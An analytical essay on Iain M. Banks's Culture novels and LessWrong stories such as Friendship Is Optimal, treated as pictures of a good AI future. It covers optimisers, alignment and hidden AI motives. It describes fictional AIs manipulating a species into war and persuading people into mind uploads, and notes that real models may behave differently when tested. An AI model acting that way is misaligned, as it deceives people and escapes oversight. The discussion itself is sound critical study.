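# Iain Banks's Culture and rationalist fiction as pictures of a good future with AI

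## The stories, their authors and three ways to read them

The Culture is a fictional interstellar society that the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks described in ten books between 1987 and 2012. Its citizens are humanoids and intelligent machines, and they have no money, laws or state. Machines called Minds, which are far more intelligent than any human, run the ships and artificial worlds where the citizens live. Some leaders of AI companies say they would like to see a future like the Culture.

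A smaller and darker group of stories comes from LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. In two of them, *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) and *Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), beings much more powerful than humans also sincerely try to make people happy, but what they do horrifies many readers.

### Banks and the Culture books

Banks (1954–2013) came from Dunfermline in Fife. He spent a happy early childhood in North Queensferry, according to the *Biography* on his official website, and then moved to Gourock on the Clyde. He graduated from the University of Stirling in 1975. *Versatile writer and pragmatic socialist*, his obituary in The Irish Times, records that he then worked as a technician at an oil-platform construction site, at an IBM computer plant and as a clerk in a London law firm. The success of *The Wasp Factory* (1984) let him write full time. He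 signed his mainstream novels Iain Banks and added the "M." for science fiction. The obituary describes his politics as a common-sense socialism with an increasingly nationalistic tint, and notes he called himself an "evangelical atheist".

Banks had the idea for the Culture by the 1970s at the latest, before the first book about it appeared. He said so in a 2010 email interview with the literary scholar Jude Roberts, who was writing a doctorate on the series; the interview was published as Roberts (2014). He had been reading a lot of science fiction and found the British kind gloomy and the American kind too right wing. He wanted to combine the thoughtfulness of British science fiction with the energy of American. He was also preparing *Use of Weapons* and wanted its hero, a supremely gifted soldier called Zakalwe, to be working for the good side. So he invented a decent society that would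 hire such a man to do its dirty work and could prove with statistics that the work was justified. Banks expected to use the idea once, but he then added his other loose ideas to it.

*Consider Phlebas* opened the series in 1987, and Banks deliberately made the Culture look like the villain at first. *The Player of Games* followed in 1988 and *Use of Weapons* in 1990. The next three novels were *Excession* (1996), *Inversions* (1998) and *Look to Windward* (2000). Banks then left the Culture alone for eight years before he returned to it with *Matter* (2008), *Surface Detail* (2010) and finally *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012). File 770's *Iain Banks Dies* counts nine Culture novels; a tenth book, *The State of the Art* (1991), collects shorter pieces. Roberts writes "eight (or nine)", presumably because *Inversions* takes place on a backward planet whose people have never heard of the Culture.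 Banks announced in April 2013 that he had only months to live, and he died of gall bladder cancer that June.

The fullest account of how the Culture works is an essay, *A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994). Banks's friend Ken MacLeod, another Scottish science fiction writer, posted it at his request on 10 August 1994 to Usenet, a network of discussion groups that predates the web. Banks begins by insisting that the Culture does not exist and is only a story. He then describes its history (a federation of seven or eight humanoid species, about nine thousand years old), population (thirty trillion), economy, machines, education and citizens' altered bodies. Much of this is easier to find in the essay than in the novels, which mostly follow people at the Culture's edges.

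The document is odd evidence, though, because Banks alternates between describing his invented society and arguing about the real world. He states as a personal conviction that a planned economy can be more productive and more moral than a market. He also holds that artificial intelligence is probably inevitable if humanity survives. A reader who rejects either claim can still enjoy the novels, but will trust the Culture less as a forecast.

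Banks did not follow the technical arguments about AI and told Roberts he was "not terribly interested" in them. He compared them to old debates in which engineers decided that no rocket could reach orbit because they had not thought of using stages. He thought that if AI was coming anyway, it was pointless to argue about whether it was possible and premature to argue about its character, though the second argument might be worth having as preparation. The LessWrong writers, by contrast, thought the character of a future AI was the urgent question and should be settled before anybody built one.

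### LessWrong and rationalist fiction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, born in Chicago in 1979, is a researcher and writer who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on the risks of advanced AI. From 2006 he wrote for *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog about errors in human judgement, alongside the economist Robin Hanson. In February 2009 he moved his essays to a new site, LessWrong. *Rat Traps*, an essay on the genre in the magazine *Asterisk*, says the writing that developed there has had an "outsized influence in Silicon Valley".

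LessWrong defines rationalist fiction as stories whose characters solve their problems by thinking, with solutions the reader could have found too. Yudkowsky had set a stricter standard in *Rationalist Fiction* (2009), where he complained that nobody can learn to reason from Sherlock Holmes, who just happens upon the right clues and deductions. He drew three requirements from A. E. van Vogt's *Null-A* novels. The hero should owe his skill to methods that other people in his world also study. The author should state at least some of those methods. The reader should see the hero apply them as events unfold, rather than hear an explanation afterwards. The only other author Yudkowsky could think of who met this standard was Marc Stiegler, in *David's Sling*.

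He then wrote his own, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which he serialised online from 2010 to 2015. It has 122 chapters and more than 660,000 words, and uses J. K. Rowling's characters to teach cognitive science and scientific method. In a 2013 survey of 1,636 LessWrong readers, a quarter said they had found the site through the story.

The label "rationalist fiction" also covers a looser kind of story, in which the author sets the rules of a world or a machine and follows them to an extreme conclusion, often a moral one. Both stories that matter here are of this kind.

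Yudkowsky wrote the novella *Three Worlds Collide* to illustrate points about rational conduct and "naturalistic metaethics", the question of what moral claims are if they have no supernatural basis. A human starship meets two alien species at once. One eats most of its own thinking, feeling children and considers this central to morality. The other, much stronger than humanity, has abolished its own pain and proposes to do the same for everyone else.

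*Friendship Is Optimal* is fan fiction about the cartoon *My Little Pony*, by a writer who uses the name Iceman. A games company builds an AI to run an online pony world and gives it a single goal, to satisfy everyone's values "through friendship and ponies". The AI must get people's consent before it copies their minds into the game, and it becomes extremely good at persuading them to give it. Iceman released the story in November 2012 on a site for pony fan fiction. In a LessWrong announcement, Iceman called it "a story about an optimizer" and thanked the forum's members for helping to edit it. Iceman later gave other writers permission to set their own stories in the same world.

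### Superintelligence, alignment and optimisers

A superintelligence is a mind that outperforms the best humans at practically every intellectual task, including planning, science and persuasion. Banks's Minds and the AI in *Friendship Is Optimal* both qualify. The definition does not specify the mind's goals.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and conduct match what people want or ought to want. What people want can differ from what they ought to want. A system that gives a gambler endless free bets satisfies one of the gambler's wants, but perhaps not one the gambler would endorse on reflection. A designer has to decide whether the system should serve what people want or what they ought to want, and whose wants count when people disagree.

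"Optimiser" is Iceman's own word for the AI in the story. An optimiser is an agent that chooses whatever action scores highest on a fixed goal. In the standard mathematical version it considers each action open to it, lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the score of each outcome by its probability, and adds up the results:

expected score of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome given the action × score of the outcome)

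The optimiser then takes the action with the largest total. Suppose one action has an even chance of scoring 10 or nothing, and another scores 4 for certain. The totals are 5 and 4, so the optimiser takes the gamble. Suppose the gamble would also flood a village, but the designer's scoring rule leaves villages out. The total is still 5, so the optimiser makes the same choice. This requires no malice, because anything left out of the score has no weight in the decision. A more capable optimiser has more actions to choose from, including drastic ones its designer never imagined.

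This model shaped early thinking about AI risk, but it does not describe every AI system. A commenter under *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms*, a LessWrong discussion, traces it to Yudkowsky's essays and to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The commenter thinks it has gained very little support, and met some contrary evidence, since the arrival of large language models, the systems behind modern chatbots. So even if a story is right about optimisers, it may be unclear how much of it applies to the machines people actually build.

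### Blueprint, thought experiment, warning

A blueprint is a design to copy. To serve as one, a story has to specify who or what makes each decision, on what information, and what happens when somebody refuses or makes a mistake. Describing contented citizens doesn't do this. The story also has to show how to get there from here, in steps that begin with existing people and institutions, so it can't just start with a splendid machine already in place.

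Banks doubted that humans could reach utopia but didn't rule it out. In an interview, Roberts asked him about a distinction he had drawn between practical and idealistic utopias. Banks answered that a practical utopia is any society run for the general benefit with whatever technology it has, so a band of hunter-gatherers could manage it. An idealistic utopia exists after scarcity has ended and can do more or less as it pleases. He thought humans as they are now were "essentially incapable" of even the practical kind and would probably have to change their genes first. But he also allowed that we might blunder into utopia anyway, possibly with help from AIs more decent than we are. Neither remark settles whether the Culture is a blueprint, since an author can design a workable society and still doubt that anyone will build it.

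In a thought experiment, the author changes a few assumptions, keeps the rest fixed and asks the reader for a judgement. Robert Nozick's experience machine, from 1974, is a clear example. He imagines a device that can give you any experience you like for the rest of your life, and asks whether you would plug in. To test whether a story works as a thought experiment, a reader can try to list the assumptions it changes, name the judgement it calls for, and then vary one assumption to see whether the judgement changes. This is hard with long novels. They contain hundreds of differences from ordinary life, and the author decides how every character feels about them, so it may be impossible to say which difference produced the reader's reaction.

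A warning traces a bad outcome to a cause that someone could have avoided. To test whether a story is a warning, a reader can find the decision where things went wrong, then ask whether the person making it could have known enough to choose differently and whether anyone in the real world faces a similar choice. If the disaster comes from bad luck, or happens only to serve the plot, the story may be frightening without being a warning. Readers also have to agree that the outcome is bad.

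None of these tests depends on whether a story ends happily, since the author picks the ending. Yudkowsky calls forgetting this "generalization from fictional evidence", which is also the title of one of the essays collected on LessWrong's *Fiction (Topic)* page. Another, by Wei Dai, usefully contrasts fictional evidence with fictional insight. A novel cannot show that machines are likely to be kind or cruel, but it can raise a possibility that its readers had overlooked.

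One work can play more than one role. A reader might treat the Culture's economy as a design, its idle citizens as a thought experiment about work, and one of its botched interventions abroad as a warning. The philosopher Stacie Friend argues that fiction is a genre, and that a genre is a way of classifying works that guides how people interpret and evaluate them. *Fiction Writing as Philosophical Methodology* (2024) takes up her account. The choice of role seems to guide readers in a similar way, so a chapter looks different depending on whether they are looking for a design or a mistake.

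Readers may also give a story a different role from the one its author had in mind. According to TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki, Iceman wrote *Friendship Is Optimal* partly to draw attention to AI safety. Another page of the wiki says some readers had to be told that the story was cosmic horror and not wish-fulfilment. In *MLP*, a long review of the cartoon, the essayist Gwern Branwen recalls an even split between people who saw a utopia and people who saw a horrifying dystopia. He says a typical reader thought the pony world would be hell and still better than the world we have. This is one well-placed observer's impression, but the disagreement has lasted. *Varieties of Doom*, a later forum essay on the ways AI might go badly, calls the story "quasi-utopian".

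Banks's stories were also misread. He called the Culture stories "me at my most didactic" and described their politics as broadly socialist or communitarian, but Roberts told him that many critics took the Culture for the American libertarian ideal. Banks replied that he hadn't known this, and asked which bit of a society without private property or money these people had missed.

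## How the Culture runs without money, laws or a state

Banks's theory of how a society could come to do without rulers and property starts with where people live. On a planet, power rests on territory. An army can surround a rebellious town, cut off its supplies and wait. In his essay on the Culture, Banks argues that this stops working once large numbers of people live permanently in space.

### Why ships and habitats escape control

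A ship or habitat far from any planet must make all or nearly all of its own air, food and energy, so a distant government or company has little to withhold when the inhabitants disobey. It can attack because life support is fragile, but it would lose whatever the habitat might have produced. It can also destroy one habitat to frighten the others. Banks thinks this usually backfires, because killing a hundred rebels leaves two or three hundred by the end of the day. He calls both states and corporations "hegemonies", and says they must win every such contest while the rebels need to win only once.

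Banks expects people inside a space habitat, who rely on one another and on the same machinery to stay alive, to develop close social bonds and property relations different from those on planets. Relations between habitats can stay casual, because none of them needs much from the rest. He sums this up as "socialism within, anarchy without", and claims that in the long run it doesn't matter what kind of economy sent the people into space.

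The first half is a serious argument about the difficulty of coercion, but it assumes self-sufficiency, which a home government would have good reason to prevent. A company that builds a habitat could remain the only supplier of a vital spare part. The second half is weaker, because Banks gives no reason to expect that a shared air supply would make people cooperate rather than obey whoever controls the valves. He also assumes that a free federation will not become a hegemony itself after it wins. He does concede that it is easiest to imagine things turning out differently in this early period.

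Banks never wrote the history of that struggle. Norman, in *The Culture of 'The Culture'*, a doctoral thesis on the series, infers a revolt against capitalism, possibly a workers' revolution, but admits that the clues are thin. Binder (2020), in *A Liberal Order Beyond Earth*, quotes a 1989 interview in which Banks said that something like the Culture "could just about evolve from capitalism". Anyone who wants to copy the Culture would need to know whether it began by revolt or by evolution. Norman thinks the missing history does no harm. He follows the literary theorist Fredric Jameson, for whom a utopia works by breaking the belief that no alternative to the present exists. This is a good defence of the novels, but it means no longer treating the essay as a set of instructions.

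### Planning, money and work

Banks compares the market to biological evolution, which tries everything and keeps what works. He grants that the market is inventive but calls it blind, and says it cannot distinguish unused material from the prolonged suffering of conscious beings. He thinks reforms drastic enough to correct this would probably cripple the efficiency that people admire in markets. Intelligent beings, he argues, can look further ahead, agree on goals and direct the same inventiveness towards them. In his view, real planned economies always lacked the constant and decisive involvement of ordinary citizens in choosing the goals and drawing up the plans.

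Banks's case for planning is mostly moral. The standard economic objection is about information. A steelmaker can learn from prices whether people want bridges more than saucepans, but a planner without prices has to find out some other way. Banks doesn't answer this objection. The political scientist Damnjanović (2023), in *Fully Automated Luxury Gay Space Communism*, cites writers who think AI could make planning extremely efficient, and the Minds would presumably be good at it. But the Culture is a poor test of planning, because Banks also removes the scarcity that makes planning difficult. He says the Culture has gone beyond a planned economy to one whose only limits are imagination, philosophy and manners.

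The Culture has no money for the same reason. In an interview that Norman quotes, Banks says a cheque book is really a ration book, which nobody needs if there is enough of everything to go round. Ownership becomes pointless too. In *The State of the Art*, a Culture ship visits Earth in 1977, and one of the crew likes local customs so much that he insists on being paid. The ship makes him a flawless diamond the size of his fist. He soon gets bored with it and leaves it lying around, and the ship eventually abandons it in orbit around Neptune.

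Some things stay scarce however good the factories are. In *Look to Windward*, a famous composer is about to premiere a new work in a stadium with limited seating. Everyone on the Orbital can have a perfect simulation of the concert, but people want to be there. They start trading favours for tickets, such as inviting people they can't stand to dinner or even agreeing to go camping with them. The local Mind is delighted that they have reinvented money. Alan Jacobs discusses the episode in *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, published in The New Atlantis, and suspects that no society can be entirely free of scarcity. He is probably right, though a shortage of concert seats doesn't threaten anyone's basic needs.

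Banks says that a machine well below the level of possible consciousness can do any job in the Culture. The Culture's AIs regard a factory computer as a glorified calculator, no more exploited than an insect that pollinates a tree whose fruit a person later eats. Humans, drones or Minds supervise the work, and Banks says they enjoy it because it is light and interesting. The Culture can adjust the amount of supervision to match the number of people who want to do it. When Roberts asked what stops the Culture from being a utopia for some at the expense of others, Banks replied that you could search it and never find anyone it oppressed or relied on for economic support.

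His reply assumes that useful labour never requires consciousness, however complicated the labour is, and that the Culture can tell which machines are conscious. Banks stipulates both, as a novelist can, but neither is obviously true. His insect example is awkward because scientists disagree about whether insects feel anything. If the Culture misjudged which machines were conscious, it would be using slave labour without knowing it.

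### Room for thirty trillion people

Most Culture citizens live on Orbitals, and Banks gives enough figures to check whether they would all fit. An Orbital is a ring that orbits a star. It is about three million kilometres in diameter and usually at least 1,000 kilometres wide. Its spin gives people on the inner surface something like gravity, as well as day and night. An AI at the centre, called the Hub, runs the transport, factories and communications.

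| Quantity | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Surface of one Orbital | 10 million km × 1,000 km | 10 billion km² |
| Compared with Earth's surface | 10 billion km² ÷ 510 million km² | about 20 times |
| Orbitals from one Earth mass | Banks's figure | 1,500 |
| People they could hold | 1,500 × 50 billion | 75 trillion |
| Orbitals needed for the Culture | 30 trillion ÷ 50 billion | 600 |
| Material needed | 600 ÷ 1,500 | 40% of Earth's mass |

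The figure of 50 billion people per Orbital fits with Banks's other remarks. He puts Earth's population at six billion and says the Culture would consider that about double what it should be, which implies about three billion. A quarter of an Orbital's surface is land, about 17 times the land on Earth. At the same density, an Orbital would hold roughly 50 billion people, or 20 per square kilometre of land.

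Banks's engineering is less exact. A ring that turns once in a time T gives Earth's gravity, g, if its radius is g × (T ÷ 2π)². With a 24-hour day, the ring would have to be about 3.7 million kilometres across, somewhat larger than Banks says. His mass budget allows only about 400 tonnes of material for each square metre of surface. That is the weight of 400 metres of water, so the seas would have to be much shallower than Earth's oceans, which average 3.7 kilometres deep. Banks admits that the ring would need materials far beyond anything we can realistically imagine, and that the strength of atomic bonds may make it impossible.

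Even so, the sums support the modest claim that planets are a wasteful way to use matter, since almost all of a planet's mass lies where nobody can live. Banks adds that the Culture would never dismantle a planet, because the loose comets and asteroids in an average solar system almost always contain enough material for at least one Orbital. Land therefore need not be scarce, but abundant energy is a bigger assumption. Norman traces the Culture's abundance to the Energy Grid, a limitless source that lies between universes. Banks says in the essay that the Grid is fake and that he has no idea what it is.

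### Manners and the slap-drone

The Culture has no laws, only what Banks calls manners. When people behave badly, others stop speaking to them, stop inviting them to parties and publish sarcastic anonymous articles about them. Theft is rare because objects have only sentimental value. Murder, which includes destroying an AI's personality, brings an offer of treatment and a slap-drone, a machine that follows the murderer for life to prevent another killing. Violent people who have not killed face milder arrangements.

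The philosopher Joseph Heath thinks that assigning a semi-intelligent drone to watch an offender at all times is an entirely plausible extension of the ankle monitor. In *Why the Culture Wins*, he reasons that a society able to do this no longer needs a criminal justice system, so the state loses one of its central functions. But somebody still has to decide who gets a drone. Banks says that nothing in the Culture is compulsory, yet Heath describes the drone as involuntary, and the essay mentions no trial, standard of proof or appeal. Binder finds a partial answer in *Surface Detail*, where the highest authority is "the court of informed public opinion". That court might treat an unpopular defendant less fairly than a judge would.

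The Culture also relies on machines to detect wrongdoing. Everyone has a terminal, a device for talking to the local Mind, and the hero of *The Player of Games* says this makes it hard to get away with anything. According to Jacobs's essay in The New Atlantis, a Mind monitors every inhabitant of its ship or Orbital, although citizens can ask it to leave them alone and it seems to comply.

The Culture provides games for people who crave power. Some games take up entire Orbitals, but most are in virtual reality, and players can become so absorbed that they forget the real world exists. A determined megalomaniac may have a starship, though not one with a Mind. If he heads for a backward planet to set himself up as a god, Contact, the branch that deals with other civilisations, will follow and stop him doing harm. AIs with similar personality problems can choose between cooperative redesign,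 a more limited role and supervised exile. If a parent mistreats a child, including by denying the child an education, people close to the family may hold a small vote and take over supervision of the child's upbringing, usually with a Mind's help.

All of this assumes very mild citizens. Banks jokes that his readers have had to accept a species with "no real greed, paranoia, stupidity, fanaticism or bigotry". Genetic changes, education and Marain, the Culture's artificial language, are supposed to explain some of it. Banks told Roberts that Marain's inventors meant it to encourage clear, rational and even humane thinking, and admitted that this made it "not really culturally neutral at all". Gossip may be enough to keep such people in order, but it is harder to say how well it would work on us. Shunning is a severe punishment in a village, where people need their neighbours. A Culture citizen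 doesn't depend on anyone else for food and can move to another Orbital, though the sarcastic articles might follow them there.

### Votes that machines carry out

Any citizen, human or machine, may call a referendum on any issue at any time, and each has one vote. If the issue affects only part of a habitat, everyone who can reasonably claim to be affected may vote. The Hub or another supervising machine usually carries out the decision. Humans take turns as liaison officers and have little executive power. One of the few rules the Culture follows strictly is that the more a person wants power, the less access to it they should have.

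Norman describes an example from *Look to Windward* in which a citizen wants to build a cable-car system across a wilderness area of an Orbital. The Hub declines to build it because the designers meant the area to be wild, but it gives him manufacturing capacity and design time and leaves him to find volunteers. Opponents called the Preservationeers start taking his work apart. A local vote fails to settle the matter, and more votes follow, including votes on who may vote, until the whole Orbital can have a say. He gets to finish the system on condition that he never builds another.

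Norman reads this as gentle satire of local government, but it also shows a problem with deciding things by vote. Somebody must first decide who has an interest and can therefore vote, and that decision is itself political. The Hub also had a good deal of influence before anyone voted. If it had refused the man a factory as well as its own labour, there might have been nothing to vote about.

It isn't clear that the votes are equal. Binder says the Culture weights them by sentience, which favours the Minds, and by how much the issue concerns the voter. That contradicts Banks's essay, which gives each voter one vote. Ships raise another difficulty, because the Mind controls the vessel its passengers live in. Banks says even the most arrogant ships at least pretend to listen when their guests suggest a detour to watch a supernova.

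Damnjanović notes that *Excession* somewhat undermines the picture of government by referendum. In a passage she quotes, a ship studying a mysterious object receives very forceful advice to keep its distance, which it could ignore in theory but has to follow in practice. In *Use of Weapons*, an agent who mentions her orders is told that the Culture doesn't have orders, only "agreed-on courses of action".

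### The right to leave

A citizen who loses a vote, or dislikes the whole arrangement, can leave. Binder argues that leaving is much easier in space than on Earth. States have already divided up all the land on Earth, so a person who leaves one state's territory enters another's. Space has enough room and material for like-minded people to start again.

The largest departure from the Culture in Banks's history came just before its war with the Idirans, a religious empire. Ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight, and the minority declared itself neutral and became known as the Peace faction. Few real states would let a large minority of their citizens leave on the eve of a war. After the war, many of the faction's members refused to rejoin unless the majority gave up the future use of force, so the two sides never fully reunited. The faction's remaining fragments include millions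 of ships and hundreds of Orbitals, and even 200 Orbitals, if full, would hold 10 trillion people.

Leaving the Culture as an individual is much harder. Citizens who renounce it for another civilisation lose access to its technology. Contact supervises their arrival to make sure they don't start with too great an advantage over the locals, and it reserves the right to interfere later. Binder thinks the loss can extend to the improvements in a citizen's own body, which would make it equivalent to withdrawing citizenship, though the essay mentions only technology.

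These conditions are reasonable, since a person with Culture equipment could easily enslave a less advanced planet. But they mean that an individual who leaves gives up a lot and remains under watch. The Peace faction avoided this loss because its members took their homes, factories and Minds with them. A group of humans whose Hub disagreed with them could move to a friendlier habitat, but they couldn't take the Orbital. The right to leave therefore protects habitats and ships very well, but protects individuals mainly when another part of the Culture will accept them.

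### Two signals that something is wrong

A society without prices or opposition parties needs another way to learn that it is failing people. Banks describes two, both based on what citizens do with their own bodies.

One sign that something is wrong in the society is that many more people choose to be one sex than the other. Almost anyone in the Culture can change sex through a mental technique that takes about a year. If life were better for men than for women, more and more people would become men, and the visible imbalance would create pressure for reform until being either sex was equally appealing and the numbers were roughly equal. The other sign is drug use. Most citizens have glands that release mood-altering drugs on command, without addiction or unpleasant side effects. Banks reasons that if everybody chose to spend most of their time drugged, the society would know that something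 was significantly wrong with reality and, one would hope, try to improve it.

Both ideas are clever, and both resemble the market he dislikes, because millions of private choices together reveal something no planner asked about. Both also rely on what people do, which may show what they want more accurately than what they tell a pollster.

The sex ratio is harder to interpret than Banks suggests, though. It is a good measure of fairness only if people change sex mainly to get better treatment, and in the Culture they also do it from curiosity and because others expect it. Binder notes that people find the hero of *The Player of Games* a little suspicious for never having tried. By convention each person also bears one child, and mothers usually avoid changing sex for the first few years afterwards. That delay alone would push the ratio towards women, even if the Culture treated everyone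 fairly.

The drug signal has a worse flaw, because the glands may relieve the discontent they are supposed to reveal. Jacobs points out in The New Atlantis that rage and resentment can hardly become habits when people can change their mood at will. A citizen who takes a small dose whenever something annoys her may never complain about it, and her drug use would be too moderate to count as a signal. Banks also does not say who must act when a signal appears, only that such mechanisms brought the Culture to a rough steady state thousands of years ago.

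### Anarchy, liberal utopia or empire

Scholars have given this society at least twenty labels, and many of their disagreements depend on whether they are describing life inside the Culture or its treatment of outsiders. Norman reviews the main positions. Patrick Thaddeus Jackson and James Heilman call it a perfect liberal utopia because it honours individual liberty, equality and reason. Chris Brown calls it a "liberal anarchic utopia" and recalls an old Marxist saying that anarchism is liberalism without a police force. The slap-drone makes that difficult to accept, since it is in effect a police officer assigned to one person. Sherryl Vint sees an empire that spreads its own values across the galaxy, a charge that rests mainly on Contact's interventions in other societies.

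Norman objects to calling the Culture liberal because he ties liberalism to capitalism, which the Culture has abolished. His objection is convincing only to readers who define liberalism by an economic system rather than by personal freedoms. Heath doubts that the Culture is a political body in any traditional sense, let alone an empire, since it has no capital city or conventional territory. He sees it as a way of life that is extremely good at getting others to adopt it.

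Damnjanović considers the choice between utopia and empire a false dilemma and prefers communism, in the luxurious, automated form described by an internet slogan from about 2015. She compares the Culture with six features of communism that the political theorist Bertell Ollman drew from Marx and Engels, including the end of private property and the withering away of the state. She finds all but one in the Culture, whose citizens she considers too individualistic to act mainly with and for others. In her account, the AIs still perform one function of a state, which is coordination.

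The hardest question for anyone who calls the Culture an anarchy is how much power that gives the Minds. Norman quotes George Woodcock's definition of anarchy as the state of being without a ruler. He thinks the Minds do some of a state's jobs, but only minimally and when a dispute requires it. Binder calls them the de facto rulers, and Heath calls the system a benevolent technocracy. The cable-car story supports Norman, because the Hub mostly stayed out of the way, but it could do so safely because nobody was challenging it. If the humans of an Orbital voted to remove their Hub, the Hub itself would normally be responsible for carrying out the decision. Banks describes no way for them to force it to obey, so the result would depend on the Mind's motives.

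## Why the Minds are kind, and what Banks leaves unexplained

Banks suggested to Wired magazine that the Culture works only because machines become intelligent enough to save us, as his interviewer reminded him in *Chris Mitchell meets the relentlessly imaginative Iain.M Banks* (1996). In the same interview, Banks said that technology is neither good nor bad and that "it's up to the user". But a Mind, unlike a hammer, has no user in that sense because it decides for itself what to do, so Banks needs some other reason to expect it to behave well.

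### What the machines want

In his 1994 essay, Banks says that other AIs have designed the Culture's AIs for virtually all of its history. These designers leave a great deal open, but they make every machine want to live, to have experiences and to understand things, and they make it enjoy its own thinking. Banks allows that real AIs might refuse to have anything to do with humans, but he thinks it quite possible that they would agree to help with the aims of the civilisation that made them, and that designers could shape the software to make this more likely.

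Banks then asks why such machines wouldn't simply take over the galaxy. His example is the von Neumann machine, a device that copies itself until nothing else is left. He argues that understanding comes from meeting something unknown, which a universe of identical copies would not contain, so an AI would find the idea mad and, worse, boring. Such machines occasionally get loose in his fictional galaxy, probably by accident. They rarely last long against wiser beings, who only want to alter their software a bit and make friends.

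A few of the Culture's own AIs also turn out badly, and they can choose redesign, a smaller role or exile. Banks attributes these failures to the way the Culture creates AIs. He presumably means that the loose design that gives the Minds such varied characters also produces an occasional bad one.

### From curiosity to kindness

Banks's list of built-in desires doesn't include a desire for anyone else's good. A machine that wants to live, experience and understand might kill humans to study them, as a collector kills beetles. The argument from boredom rules out a uniform universe, but a universe full of varied wars and diseases wouldn't be boring. Banks also assumes that boredom comes with intelligence. An optimiser would never tire of a high score unless its designer had made variety part of the goal, and its good behaviour would then come from the designer's choice, not from its intelligence.

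The novels show some of the warmth that the essay lacks. The literary scholar Fetlińska gathers many examples in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series* (2018). A ship in *Excession* considers it a duty to get to know the people on board and empathise with them, and says that this quickly leads to an interest in people, even a fascination. Ships gossip with one another about how former passengers' careers and relationships turned out. Some Minds say they would die to protect the humans in their care. Fetlińska argues that the Minds look after humans because the two have so much in common. Both have strong emotions, depend on a physical body and make sense of life by telling stories.

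This is more convincing than curiosity alone, but resemblance can't be enough. Humans share emotions, bodies and stories, yet they have often treated each other terribly. The ship's fondness for its passengers also grew out of a duty to empathise, and Banks doesn't say where that duty came from.

Humans also compete for the Minds' attention with the universes that Minds invent in their spare time. These universes have different physical laws, and a Mind playing in them can become so absorbed that it forgets the real one exists. If Minds wanted only novelty, they would surely find more of it there than in conversation with us. *Excession* explains that they can't stay there safely because a Mind still depends on its hardware, and anyone who finds the off switch can shut it down. This gives a Mind a strong reason to guard its ship, but no reason to be kind to the passengers.

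A Mind's built-in desires are not necessarily permanent either. The Hub that runs the Orbital in *Look to Windward* fought in the Idiran War, lost its twin Mind there and has decided to die. It waits until the light of a star destroyed in that war reaches the Orbital, makes sure its disappearance won't kill any humans, and then destroys itself. *Look to Windward by Iain M. Banks* (2013), a review of the novel, attributes this to the Culture's habit of interfering abroad. Human citizens get over the consequences after a short sadness, but the Minds have to live with what they did and understand it far better. If a Mind can lose its wish to live, it could presumably lose its fondness for people too, although this one cared for them to the end.

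### Who set the first machines' values

The phrase "for virtually all of the Culture's history" leaves out the beginning, when somebody other than an AI must have built the first AIs. Banks says only that the Culture's formation was much more troubled than its later manner would suggest, and that the story is too complicated to tell in the essay. He comes closest to an answer in chapter 6 of *Look to Windward*, in a passage that Fetlińska quotes. He writes that anyone who builds a being that could become much greater than themselves has an interest in not building one that loathes them. This gives a motive for building kind machines but doesn't explain how to build them.

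According to the same chapter, AIs keep something of the character of the species that made them. Various civilisations have tried to build "perfect AIs" with none of their makers' values or assumptions. These machines Sublime almost at once, leaving ordinary reality for another plane of existence. *Look to Windward by Iain M. Banks* notes that the Culture is more or less alone in finding this "almost a personal insult".

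The passage explains more about the Minds than anything in the essay, part of which it contradicts. In 1994 Banks called the galaxy inexhaustibly interesting, a playground for machines, but in his fiction by 2000, a machine without inherited bias leaves it at once. It follows that the Minds stay, and care about people, because their makers passed on a bias towards doing so. Intelligence alone does not produce kindness in Banks's universe, and the blogger boristhebrave (2025) points out in *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* that the novels contain plenty of superintelligences outside the Culture that don't share its values.

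If machines take after their makers, the makers need to be good, which is awkward for Banks's hopes about us. He told Roberts that humans are too inclined to irrationality, xenophobia and violence. He also said that to become like the Culture we would have to develop AIs and "let them be themselves", which he called a big ask. He never explained how machines that inherit our character would turn out more decent than we are. Perhaps we could pass on our ideals without our habits, as parents try to do, but machines might pick up the habits too, as children do.

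Even good makers would struggle to preserve their values through a long line of machines that design other machines. Suppose each generation has a 99% chance of passing on its concern for humans undamaged. After 100 generations, the chance that the concern has survived every step is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The Culture is about nine thousand years old, so its Minds must have some way of finding and correcting mistakes.

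### Minds that nobody may read

The most direct way to check a Mind's motives would be to look inside it. But thought and memory are practically the only private property the Culture recognises, and its citizens consider reading someone else's mind the worst possible manners. In *Excession*, a ship called the Grey Area reads minds anyway. The other ships despise it and call it Meatfucker, but they don't take away its ability to do so.

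The taboo on reading minds is some of the best evidence that the Minds are kind, because they could easily read every human under their care and choose not to. It also makes bad Minds harder to find. If Minds can judge each other only by conduct, one that has terrible intentions but behaves well will go unnoticed. Healthy Minds can redesign or exile a bad one only after somebody has noticed a problem, and only if they are strong enough to insist. Neither remedy would work against a fault that all the Minds shared, since none of them would see it as a fault.

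No taboo stops researchers from looking inside real AI models, but they can't interpret most of what they find. They can test how a model behaves, read the reasoning it writes before it answers, and connect some of its internal activity to particular concepts. But a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, and its written reasoning may leave out what led to the answer. These methods can expose some bad motives, but they can't yet prove that a model has good ones, or that it would keep them if it had as much power as a Hub.

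### The war in *Excession*

The Minds behave worst in *Excession*. A perfectly black sphere appears in space and resists every attempt to examine it. An informal group of Minds called the Interesting Times Gang takes charge of the Culture's response. The Affront, an expanding and extremely cruel species, wants the sphere too, and seizes a store of mothballed Culture warships to get it. Members of the Gang had manipulated the Affront into doing this because they thought they had a moral duty to end its cruelty and wanted an excuse for war. Other Minds work against these members.

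The Gang also asks for help from the Sleeper Service, a gigantic ship that has officially left the Culture. It is an Eccentric, the Culture's word for a Mind that has drifted away from the others in its values or behaviour. When the stolen warships approach the sphere, the Sleeper Service produces 80,000 remote-controlled warships of its own. The sphere sends a wave of destructive energy towards the ship. In desperation, the ship transmits a complete copy of its mind into the sphere, and the wave stops. The sphere then vanishes and the brief war ends.

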